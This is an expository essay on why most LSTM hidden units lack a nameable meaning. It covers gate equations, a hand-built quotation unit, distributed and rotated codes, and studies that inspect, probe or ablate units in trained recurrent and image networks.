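# Why most LSTM hidden units resist interpretation

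## What an LSTM unit is and what it means to interpret one

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a type of recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each item to the next. Each number in the list belongs to one unit. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design, and by the mid-2010s it was a standard tool for speech recognition, translation, handwriting and text modelling. Transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, have since taken over most language work. Researchers who have looked inside trained LSTMs have found a few units that follow something a person can name, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks. In most of the language models they have examined, the majority of units follow nothing that anyone has managed to name.

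### A vector that changes at every step

The simplest recurrent network keeps a single vector h, its hidden state. At each step it computes a new one, h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), where x(t) is the current input, W and U are learned weight matrices, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows why this vector matters with a small example. A network learning to predict the next character of "hello" receives the letter l twice. After the first l it should predict another l, and after the second it should predict o. The input is the same both times, so the network needs h to tell the two cases apart.

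Such a network is hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps to work out how each weight should change, and every step multiplies the signal by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that the signal therefore tends to blow up or fade. A factor of 0.9, for example, leaves about 0.003% of it after 100 steps. To prevent this, they designed a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, so that its value and the error signal pass from step to step unchanged. But the same incoming weights then had to let in the input worth storing and keep out everything that came later. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates around the unit, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step.

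The original LSTM cell had an input gate and an output gate. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers et al. (2000) added a forget gate because the stored value could grow indefinitely without resets. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 experimental runs and found the forget gate to be one of the design's two most critical components.

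### The equations

The version below leaves out "peepholes", extra connections from the stored values to the gates that some LSTMs have.

```
i = σ(Wi x(t) + Ri h(t−1) + bi)       input gate
f = σ(Wf x(t) + Rf h(t−1) + bf)       forget gate
o = σ(Wo x(t) + Ro h(t−1) + bo)       output gate
g = tanh(Wg x(t) + Rg h(t−1) + bg)    candidate value

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g             cell state
h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))                 hidden state
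```

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Each W and R is a matrix of learned weights, and each b is a vector of learned constants.

A single unit is one coordinate of all these vectors. It has a stored value, its entry in c, and a value that it passes on, its entry in h. A forget gate near 1 keeps the stored value, and one near 0 erases it. The candidate is the new content that can be added to the stored value, and it lies between −1 and 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the "input node", and Greff and colleagues call it the "block input". The input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives.

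All the gates depend on the whole of h(t−1), so every unit can influence every other unit's gates. But stored values never mix directly, because the only old stored value in a unit's sum is its own. This is a reason to treat a unit as a compartment with its own contents.

Whether a researcher looks at c or h also matters, because a unit with a closed output gate can hold a value in c that does not show in h. Karpathy coloured text by h in his blog post, while Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) coloured it by tanh(c) in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*.

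### A quotation unit built by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights for a cell that tracks quotations is "a simple exercise". One solution needs only two inputs. Let x be 1 when the current character is a straight quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let h be the unit's own output from the step before. Then set

```
f = σ(8 − 16x)
i = σ(−8 + 16x − 24h)
g = tanh(3x)
o = σ(8)
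```

On an ordinary character the forget gate stands at 0.9997 and the candidate is zero, so the unit keeps whatever it has. On a quotation mark the forget gate drops to 0.0003 and the old value goes. Whether anything replaces it depends on the input gate, which opens on a mark only if the unit was off. The term −24h does this work, and the unit needs it because the same character opens and closes a quotation. Here is the unit reading "yes", with a space on either side (the output gate stays at 1.00 throughout):

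| Character | f | i | g | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| opening mark | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| y | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| e | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| closing mark | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| space | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The stored value decays slightly, to 0.92 after 230 characters. If the 8 in the forget gate's formula were a 5, it would decay to 0.21, so a unit that has to hold a value for a long time needs a forget gate very close to 1.

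The design does not fix the direction of the signal. If we reverse the sign of g and of the weight on h, the unit has a value of −0.76 inside quotations and works just as well. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that artificial units use no extra energy when active. Some of them mark a category by switching off, so a search for interpretable units has to include those as well as units that switch on.

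### Features and codes

"Being inside a quotation" is an example of a feature, a property of the input or its context that the network represents. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word more broadly, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. In practice, then, people draw up the list of features.

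A network can carry a feature in one unit, as above, or spread it over several. Suppose a toy network has five units, each either on (1) or off (0), and reads four kinds of text:

| Unit | In a quotation | In brackets | In a web address | In a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Units 1 and 2 form a local code for quotations, meaning that one unit, or a few redundant ones, represents that feature and no other. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares this to a keyboard, where each key stands for one character. Units 3 to 5 represent the remaining features in a distributed code, in which many units together represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features. If unit 3 is on, the text may be in brackets or in a web address, and unit 4 is needed to tell which.

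Units 3, 4 and 5 are also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Whether features are unrelated is a human judgement. For example, unit 5 is on in web addresses and in numbers, so someone could describe it as a detector of text that is not ordinary words and count it as interpretable.

Ten on/off units can represent at most ten items in a local code, but a distributed code can represent 1,024 if every combination stands for something. However, distributed patterns can become ambiguous when features occur together. A web address inside brackets would switch on units 3, 4 and 5, but so would any other pair of the three features that share those units, so you can't tell from the pattern which pair is present.

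Sparse codes lie between the extremes. In a sparse code, only a small set of units is strongly active for any one input, and each input has a different set. Sparseness and selectivity are easy to confuse. A code is sparse if few units are active for each input, which can be counted down a column of the table, while a unit is selective if few inputs activate it, which can be counted along a row. Every column here has two active units out of five, so the code is equally sparse for all four inputs, but the units differ in selectivity because units 1 and 2 each respond to one kind of text and the others each respond to two.

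Averages do not distinguish sparseness from selectivity, because Foldiak and Endres note that for on/off units the two averages are equal (0.4 in this table). Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, describe how much the two properties can differ within a network, which can activate few units per input while each of those units responds to many different inputs. The units of a sparse network may therefore still resist interpretation.

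Real units take graded values, so selectivity needs a formula. Bowers and colleagues used a strict measure, the smallest gap in activity between any input that has the feature and any input that lacks it. A looser measure, one of those compared in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), is the mean activity with the feature minus the mean without it, divided by the sum of the two means. This measure can greatly overrate a unit. A unit that is on for 10% of quoted characters and off for all other text gets a perfect score of 1, although it misses the other 90%.

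The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. For each threshold on the unit's activity, the curve plots the share of inputs with the feature that exceed the threshold against the share of inputs without the feature that do. The AUC is the probability that a random input with the feature produces higher activity than a random input without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The unit overrated by the earlier measure has an AUC of 0.55.

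### Looking, probing and ablating

The simplest way to study a unit is to run text through the network and colour each character by the unit's activity, as Karpathy did. This doesn't require a list of features in advance, so it can reveal one that nobody had thought to test. But the researcher judges from the passages displayed and may settle on the first description that seems to fit. Colouring one unit at a time also misses features that only a combination of units represents, and even if a unit matches a feature well, the rest of the network may not use it. Karpathy himself called a lot of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy".

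A linear probe uses all the units at once. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a tool for studying the layers of a network. The researcher labels many inputs as having the feature or not, then trains a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the units' activities with a threshold. In the toy table, weights of +1, +1 and −1 on units 3, 4 and 5 give a total of 2 for brackets and 0 for everything else, so the probe identifies brackets perfectly although no single unit does. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that any one unit is interpretable.

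A probe's success also does not show that the network uses what the probe extracts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution about what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information. Failure is just as hard to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that people often take a poor score to mean that the property is absent. Lee and colleagues recount a case where that inference would have been wrong. Linear probes on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. The information was present under a different description, and accuracy reached 99% when the researchers used the probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces.

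Ablation, or lesioning, means fixing a unit's activity, usually at zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do. It is the only one of these methods that intervenes, so only it can show that the network depends on a unit. However, redundancy can hide that dependence. If unit 1 is removed from the toy network, unit 2 still carries the information about quotations. Bowers and colleagues encountered this problem in a simple recurrent network (not an LSTM) with 200 hidden units that had learned to recall lists of words. Two of its units switched on selectively for words containing the letter i. Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing an i, while removing the other, which had a near-perfect selectivity of 0.99, did no damage.

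Zero is not always a neutral value either. In the hand-built quotation unit, it means "outside a quotation". Fixing that unit at zero would do no harm outside quotations, so a test on text with few quotations could easily miss the unit's importance.

### The puzzle

LSTMs keep track of what they read. Karpathy and colleagues trained them to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and compared them with a model that looks up statistics on the preceding 20 characters. The best LSTM had a lower average prediction error (1.082 against 1.195), even though the lookup model took up 3 gigabytes and their largest saved network took up 11 megabytes. The LSTM's advantage was clearest on characters that depend on something much earlier in the text, such as a closing bracket.

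Yet when Karpathy went through the cells of such networks, he estimated that about 5% had learned something interpretable. A large portion of the rest did nothing he could interpret, and he described the hidden state as "largely distributed". The LSTM equations allow any number of units, from none to all, to work like the quotation unit. Training produces a few units with a plain meaning and many without one, and an explanation has to cover both.

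## What people found when they inspected units one by one

An LSTM could in principle contain a unit like the hand-built quotation unit, but in 2015 there were reasons to doubt that training would produce one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and might never reach such a neat solution. It also usually sends the error signal back over a limited number of characters, so the network gets no direct training signal for longer dependencies. As far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had found such a unit in a network trained on real text. They looked for some in character-level models, which read and predict text one character at a time.

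### A novel and an operating system

They chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. *War and Peace* is 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is 6.2 million characters in which brackets, comments and indentation follow strict rules. On each text they trained LSTMs, simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM), with one to three layers. The single-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, with about 50,000 to 1.3 million learned numbers. Two layers worked better than one, but adding a third gave mixed results. LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well, and clearly better than the simple networks.

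Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the activity of single units in their best LSTMs. One unit tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and decaying with every character until the line ended. This is useful in *War and Peace*, where the file has a line break about every 70 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting those breaks than the model that looks up the preceding 20 characters. Other units switched on inside quotations, inside comments or strings of text in the code, or inside the brackets that follow an "if". Another became more active as the code became more deeply indented.

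The quotation unit held its value for about 230 characters in one passage, although training sent the error signal back only 100 characters. Training therefore never adjusted a weight directly because of an opening quotation mark that far back. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units develop on shorter passages and then keep working on longer ones. This is plausible because holding a value for one more character takes the same gate settings at the 200th character as at the 10th.

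Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). They found several units whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and describe these units as nearly perfect at accumulating their input. The 0.9 threshold is too low to establish that, because with a forget gate at 0.91, a stored value halves in about seven characters. The forget gate in the hand-built unit was at 0.9997.

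The gate statistics rule out the possibility that the units nobody could interpret were switched off. No output gate was always closed, so every unit passed something on to the rest of the network at least some of the time. No forget gate was always closed either, so no unit discarded its past at every step. In the first layer, however, most gates usually stayed between 0.1 and 0.9. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models and could not explain it. A half-open gate neither fully keeps a value nor fully replaces it, so I expect few clear on/off units in that layer.

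Comparing a large and a small LSTM gives a hint about what the other units do. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever a model gave the correct next character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM for *War and Peace* had 26 times as many parameters as the best of the smallest models and made about 44,000 fewer errors. A lookup model using at most nine preceding characters could have avoided about 36,000 of those 44,000 errors, so most of the gain from extra capacity came from short-range patterns of spelling and wording. There are many such patterns and few have names, so a unit that helps with several might well look meaningless to a person, though nobody checked this unit by unit.

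### Where the 5% figure comes from

The text of the paper doesn't include the share of cells that were interpretable. The often-repeated figure of about 5%, which would be about 26 units in a layer of 512, comes from a blog post that Karpathy published on 21 May 2015. He describes those cells as having "quite interesting and interpretible algorithms" but doesn't state how many cells he looked at, which of his models they came from or what a cell had to do to qualify. The figure is therefore best read as an experienced researcher's impression.

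The post describes four units from a model of Wikipedia, which Karpathy picked because he found them interesting or interpretable. One is active in web addresses, and another is active between the double square brackets that mark a link. A third changes steadily from the beginning of a link to its end. The fourth switches off sharply after the first "w" of "www".

Some of Karpathy's explanations are guesses. The link unit stays off after one square bracket and switches on only after the second, so something in the network has to count brackets. He supposes a different unit does the counting, but he doesn't identify it. He calls his conclusions hand-wavy because the hidden state is "largely distributed".

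Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a single layer of 256 units on English Wikipedia text. For each unit, they listed the five inputs that produced the strongest activity, positive or negative, and looked for a pattern. About 40 units, or 16%, seemed meaningful to them, roughly three times the earlier figure.

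With only five contexts per unit, some sets will look alike by chance. Suppose an observer has 50 unrelated descriptions, each of which fits a fifth of all contexts. If each unit's five contexts were chosen at random, about 4 of the 256 units would appear to follow one of the descriptions. If each description fitted a third of all contexts, about 48 units would. A count of 40 is therefore hard to interpret without a rule for how specific a description has to be.

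The contexts that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez print are much more alike than chance would produce, but they can still fit more than one description. The unit they call the punctuation unit seems to respond to closing punctuation. All five of its strongest contexts end with a year followed by a full stop or a closing bracket, as in "in 1921." So "the end of a date" describes them equally well, and one would have to look at the unit's activity on other punctuation to choose between the two descriptions.

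### A unit for the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez were most interested in a unit they call the word unit. Its activity often peaks at the end of a word. It also peaks at some boundaries between morphemes (meaningful parts of a word) within words, such as after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think the unit is more likely to signal the end of a familiar sequence of letters than to predict the space that usually follows a word. Their evidence is that the unit did not peak at a closing bracket, which a space also tends to follow, and that its activity across the whole training text had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space.

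The unit would then detect morphemes only where they look like complete words. A further experiment supports this reading for the network as a whole. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a second network to mark morpheme boundaries using the language model's hidden state, and scored it with F1, which penalises both missed and false boundaries. It scored 69 out of 100 on boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing", and only 28 on the others, as in "dis+like". It also split "antenna" after "ant".

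*Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) points out that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained their model on text with spaces, so the unit might just be predicting spaces. The study ruled out this explanation for its own models by using text without spaces, in several languages. It calculated the correlation between every unit's activity and the last position in a word. Very few units had a high correlation, but in each language the LSTM unit selected for closer study had most of its peaks at word boundaries. This is stronger evidence than a striking picture because the same test covered every unit.

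### Looking at groups of units

Colouring text by one unit at a time is slow, and other researchers soon built tools that show many units at once. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) describe a tool that lets the user select a phrase, such as "a little prince", and set a threshold. The tool finds every unit whose value stays above the threshold for the whole phrase, and the user can narrow the selection to units that were below it just before or just after. It then searches the rest of the text for passages where many of the same units are above the threshold.

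Strobelt and colleagues tried their tool on a two-layer LSTM that predicted the next word in newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" brought up other noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. They state that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis, so they checked separately, on a large set of labelled phrases, whether the combinations of active units separated noun phrases from verb phrases. The combinations did, although nobody had trained the model to tell the two apart.

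In LSTMs trained on text and biological data, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotations, brackets and commas. In an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. They attribute the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the music, but they did not count interpretable units in either kind of model, so we don't know how large the difference is.

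More than one unit can track the same feature, even a very regular one. Strobelt and colleagues trained another LSTM on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four levels deep. When they selected a passage at the fourth level, they found several units that were on for that level. Someone who coloured the text by only one of these units would have seen a clean detector for the fourth level but missed the other units that detect it.

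Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a tool called RNNVis, which links units to words. For an LSTM, it measures how much a word changes a unit's stored value:

```
s_i(w) = average of [c_i(t) − c_i(t−1)] over all steps t at which the input is word w
```

A large positive or negative score means the word tends to push unit i strongly in one direction. RNNVis describes each unit by the words with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

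Ming and colleagues found that each word generally changes almost every unit, and that a unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. They conclude that the information in the hidden state is highly distributed. The number of units that change is weak evidence for this, because an LSTM's equations make some change almost unavoidable. Even the hand-built quotation unit, which nobody would call distributed, has a stored value that shrinks slightly with each ordinary character. The size of the changes matters more, and Ming and colleagues found that an LSTM's responses were generally much sparser than those of a simple recurrent network. A better reason to expect difficulty naming a unit is that it may respond strongly to many words.

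RNNVis deals with this by sorting units and words into groups at the same time, so that the words in a group are strongly associated with the units in the matching group. Ming and colleagues applied it to an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, again trained on newspaper text, and asked for ten groups. One group of words contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the fact that all of them can specify a following noun. So a group of units can have a fairly clear grammatical role even when the individual units are hard to interpret.

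They also looked at some single units. Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

The groupings helped Ming and colleagues find an imbalance in their training data. They trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews, and its units and words fell into a positive and a negative group. But obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display. They checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the model, those words appeared.

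Because the scores average over contexts, they can miss a unit that responds to the same character in opposite ways. In the hand-built quotation unit, an opening mark raises the stored value by about 1, and a closing mark, which is the same character, lowers it by about 1. The average change is close to zero, so a perfect quotation unit would seem unrelated to quotation marks. RNNVis can also display the spread of a unit's responses, which would reveal the problem, but the grouping uses only the averages.

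### Units with several jobs

*Interpreting neurons in an LSTM network*, by Galstyan and Khachatrian, examines how units share work in a network that converts Armenian written in Latin letters back into Armenian script. The task requires many small decisions. For example, a Latin "t" can stand for any of three Armenian letters. The network combines two LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards. For each decision, Galstyan and Khachatrian compared a unit's values when a particular answer was correct with its values when that answer was wrong. The resulting score is 0 if the two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

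Unit 70 of the forward LSTM scored 0.95 on whether an "s" was the second half of a two-letter spelling such as "ts". It scored 0.81 on the same question about "h", which often follows "c", and 0.61 on a decision about the letter "o". A single description, "the second letter of a pair", would cover the first two and leave only the decision about "o" unexplained.

Galstyan and Khachatrian found that even the simplest decisions involved many units and that most units took part in several decisions. Among the exceptions, one unit was active only on a common Armenian suffix, written "tyun" in Latin letters, and another was active everywhere except there.

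In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking* (Stepanik, 2023), no single unit stood out. The data came from 100 people who played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a computer program. The program played at one of three levels. At level 0 it chose each move with a fixed probability, at level 1 it played the best reply to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it played the best reply to a level-1 player. Stepanik trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict the program's next move from the preceding rounds. Excluding rounds in which the program had moved at random, the LSTM was right 92% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

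He then trained small classifiers to identify the program's level from the activity of all 50 units. After a few rounds of play, they were right in over 99% of test cases. When he spliced together games at two different levels, the classifiers were briefly uncertain and then identified the new level. But when he looked at the units individually, he saw no obvious match with the level or with any other variable he expected to matter. The network seems to have needed most of its units, since accuracy fell when he used fewer than 50 and did not improve significantly when he used more.

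Stepanik concludes that a combination of units encodes the level. He may be right, but his evidence leaves some room for doubt. He inspected the units by eye and did not score each one against the level, so he could have missed a weak or noisy match. Each classifier also had a hidden layer, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe, so it could have computed the level from a record of recent moves even if the LSTM never represented the level itself. Stepanik acknowledges that the network may distinguish several strategies without representing them as levels of reasoning.

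### Who picks the examples

Most of the units known from these studies were chosen because a researcher found them interesting. Karpathy showed four that he thought interesting, and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez discussed three of "the more interesting units" out of about 40. Lecture slides by Fei-Fei Li, Justin Johnson and Serena Yeung present the work of Karpathy and colleagues under the heading "Searching for interpretable cells". Ming and colleagues complained that earlier visualisations showed a few selected units that might be easy to interpret.

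A single unit that reliably tracks quotations is enough to show that training can produce one. To estimate how common such units are, someone has to examine every unit, or a random sample, and apply the same rule to each. Published examples aren't a random sample, because a paper is more likely to print a unit that switches on neatly inside quotations than one that flickers for no apparent reason.

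Selection affects how a unit is described as well as which unit is chosen. In slides from the University of Edinburgh, students see a coloured passage and have to suggest what the unit is doing. Researchers do much the same, and in both cases the description is poorly supported if the only evidence for it is the passages that suggested it. A unit that seems to detect quotations might be responding to dialogue or to short sentences, since all three often occur together in a novel. Testing the unit on new text where they occur separately would show which one it responds to.

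Inspection can also make a network look less interpretable than it is. Stepanik looked for variables he expected to find, and anyone who colours text can find only patterns they recognise on a page. If a unit reliably tracked a spelling pattern that has no name in English, an observer might count it as uninterpretable. The 5% figure may therefore be too low, though it may also be too high because people too readily accept patterns they recognise.

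## First explanation: features lie along directions that no single unit matches

A unit may look meaningless because it carries only a small part of a feature spread over many units. Colouring text by that unit's activation would then show only a fragment of the feature. This idea predates the LSTM and comes from the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units and saw good reasons for a network to spread its features out.

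### Why spread a feature over many units

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) argues that the obvious design, in which each thing gets its own unit, wastes capacity. An on/off unit conveys one bit on average if it is on half the time, and much less if it is rarely on. With one unit for each of ten equally common items, each unit is on a tenth of the time and conveys about 0.47 bits. If each unit conveyed a full bit, the same ten units could represent 1,024 items, the figure given earlier for a distributed code.

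Hinton and colleagues extend the argument to quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot. Each unit responds to dots within some zone, and the zones overlap. Larger zones make the code more accurate, because the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a moving dot crosses more edges when the zones are larger. In k dimensions the accuracy is proportional to n r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate, although every unit becomes less specific. The advantage lasts only while few features occur at once, because with several dots in each zone, the pattern no longer shows where each one is.

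Overlapping patterns also let a network apply what it learns about one animal to similar ones. Suppose units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are on for chimpanzees, units 1, 2, 3 and 5 are on for gorillas, and the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If training raises the weight from each active unit to "likes onions" by 0.25, the total for chimpanzees rises by 1 and the total for gorillas by 0.75, before the network has seen any data on gorillas. If other apes that share units 1 to 3 turn out not to like onions, training lowers the shared weights again, and the fact ends up stored mostly in the weight from unit 4. With one unit per animal, learning about chimpanzees would not change the total for gorillas unless the designer added another mechanism.

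In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected the hypothesis that single units have meanings like those of words, holding instead that the concepts people use are encoded across many units. He argued that units can do only simple arithmetic, so a network of units with word-like meanings might explain how fast people name words but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.

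One of his examples is a model of English past tenses that represents "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A unit for that feature would have an exact description in phonetics, but few people would guess it from coloured text.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, applied the argument to recurrent networks. If a network had one unit for "subject", a sentence with several clauses would need several such units, and nobody could know in advance how many to provide. Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 vocabulary items, many with nested clauses. He then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the hidden states varied most, and found the grammatical relations and the nesting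 in patterns over many units. However, principal components usually mix many units even where a single unit would do as well, so his result shows that informative directions exist, but not that single units would have failed.

### A distributed code can have readable units

This does not yet explain why units resist interpretation. For example, ten units could each represent one yes/no property of an animal, such as whether it has fur or lives in water. Together they could distinguish 1,024 animals, and similar animals would have similar patterns, but every unit would still have a plain meaning.

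Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, give a similar example in which each word is represented by its number of vowels, consonants and other symbols. This code is distributed with respect to words, but one of its dimensions represents only vowels. They call a code "human-interpretable" if each dimension has a specific meaning, and "decodable" if someone can recover the information from the whole vector, even if its dimensions are obscure. Either kind of code can provide the benefits that Hinton and colleagues describe. To account for obscure units, the explanation needs the further assumption that the network's features lie along directions that don't coincide with its units.

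### A rotation that hides two features

Take two features, a and b, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. A network could give each its own unit, or it could store them in two units as

```
u1 = (a + b)/√2
u2 = (a − b)/√2
```

| a | b | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Unit u1 has the same value for a alone as for b alone, so it does not distinguish them. Unit u2 has the same value when both are present as when neither is. A linear readout of the two units together recovers both features exactly, because a = (u1 + u2)/√2 and b = (u1 − u2)/√2. On a graph with u1 and u2 as its axes, the two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes. The change from features to units is a rotation, apart from a flipped sign, and it preserves the distance between any two states.

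When only two features are mixed, single units still reveal a lot about them. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, u1 still has an AUC of 0.875 for both a and b. In a large layer, mixing hides the features almost completely. Suppose a random rotation spreads 512 independent features of equal strength over 512 units. The typical correlation between a unit and a feature is then 1/√512, or about 0.04, and even the best unit for a given feature reaches only about 0.14. A linear probe could still recover every feature, but someone who inspected the units one at a time would find nothing.

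In the purest form of this explanation, meaning belongs to directions, and the units are an arbitrary set of axes. Many researchers now assume the first part. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions, partly because of a well-known result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". But its list of supporting findings also includes interpretable single units in recurrent networks, which are hard to explain if the axes are arbitrary.

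### Units against random directions in image networks

Early direct comparisons of units with other directions used networks that classify images, so they bear on LSTMs only by analogy. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on photographs. They collected the images outside the training set that activated a single unit most, then did the same for random directions, which are sums of all the units with random weights. The images looked coherent in both cases. For example, the top digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains most of the meaning.

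They judged this by eye, from a short row of images at a time. An observer can often find something that a few extreme examples have in common, as with the five contexts per unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez examined. Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledge that top images reveal little about how a network responds to other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They used images in which people had marked the areas showing about 1,200 concepts, and called a unit a detector if the area where it was most active overlapped enough with a concept's marked area. They tested a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes, and then random rotations of that layer. Rotation cut the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and the number fell gradually as the angle grew. The next layer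 could reverse the rotation exactly, so the rotated layer was just as good for telling images apart. In the longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

The two findings are compatible because a random direction can have top images that look alike without matching any concept across a whole dataset. The second test is stricter and therefore more informative, though it can only detect concepts on the list. A fifth of the detected concepts remained in that test, so some random directions match a concept too.

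Later work suggests why the units of these networks are special. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, another image network. ResNet-50 applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to each unit separately. Rotation again made the layer less interpretable. They then trained a version without the ReLU at the outputs they were examining, and rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, which also has no such function at that point, rotation increased the number. Even before rotation, the modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt had far fewer interpretable units than the original ResNet-50.

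In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, applying tanh along a chosen set of directions other than the units. After training, the activity clustered around those directions or their opposites and showed no alignment with the units. Nothing had squashed the activity before it was measured, so training must have produced the clusters. The experiment is relevant here because an LSTM also applies tanh along particular directions, those of its individual units. However, clustering along a direction does not prove that the direction has a meaning a person could name.

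### What the LSTM equations permit

One way to reorganise a trained LSTM layer without changing its predictions is to reorder its units. If units 3 and 7 swap places and take their weights with them, every equation still holds, because all the operations on c and h outside the weighted sums act on one unit at a time.

Another way is to flip signs, as with the hand-built quotation unit. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing a unit's candidate reverses its stored value and its output. The gates keep their values if the weights that read that output change sign as well. For a reordering P and a diagonal matrix S of +1s and −1s, the changes are

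```
Reordering:   W → P W,     R → P R Pᵀ,    b → P b      (gates and candidate)

Sign flips:   Wg → S Wg,   Rg → S Rg S,   bg → S bg    (candidate)
              R → R S                                  (three gates)
```

with a matching change wherever a later layer reads h. Neither operation can hide a feature. A quotation unit remains a quotation unit in a different position or with the opposite sign.

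A general rotation fails, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose the network stores u1 and u2 and has to keep feature a and erase feature b. With one feature per unit, it would set a's forget gate to 1 and b's to 0. In the rotated code, both u1 and u2 have to become (u1 + u2)/2. If both features are present, u1 must change from 1.41 to 0.71, and u2 from 0 to 0.71. A forget gate of 0.5 produces the change in u1, but no forget gate can produce the change in u2, because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0.

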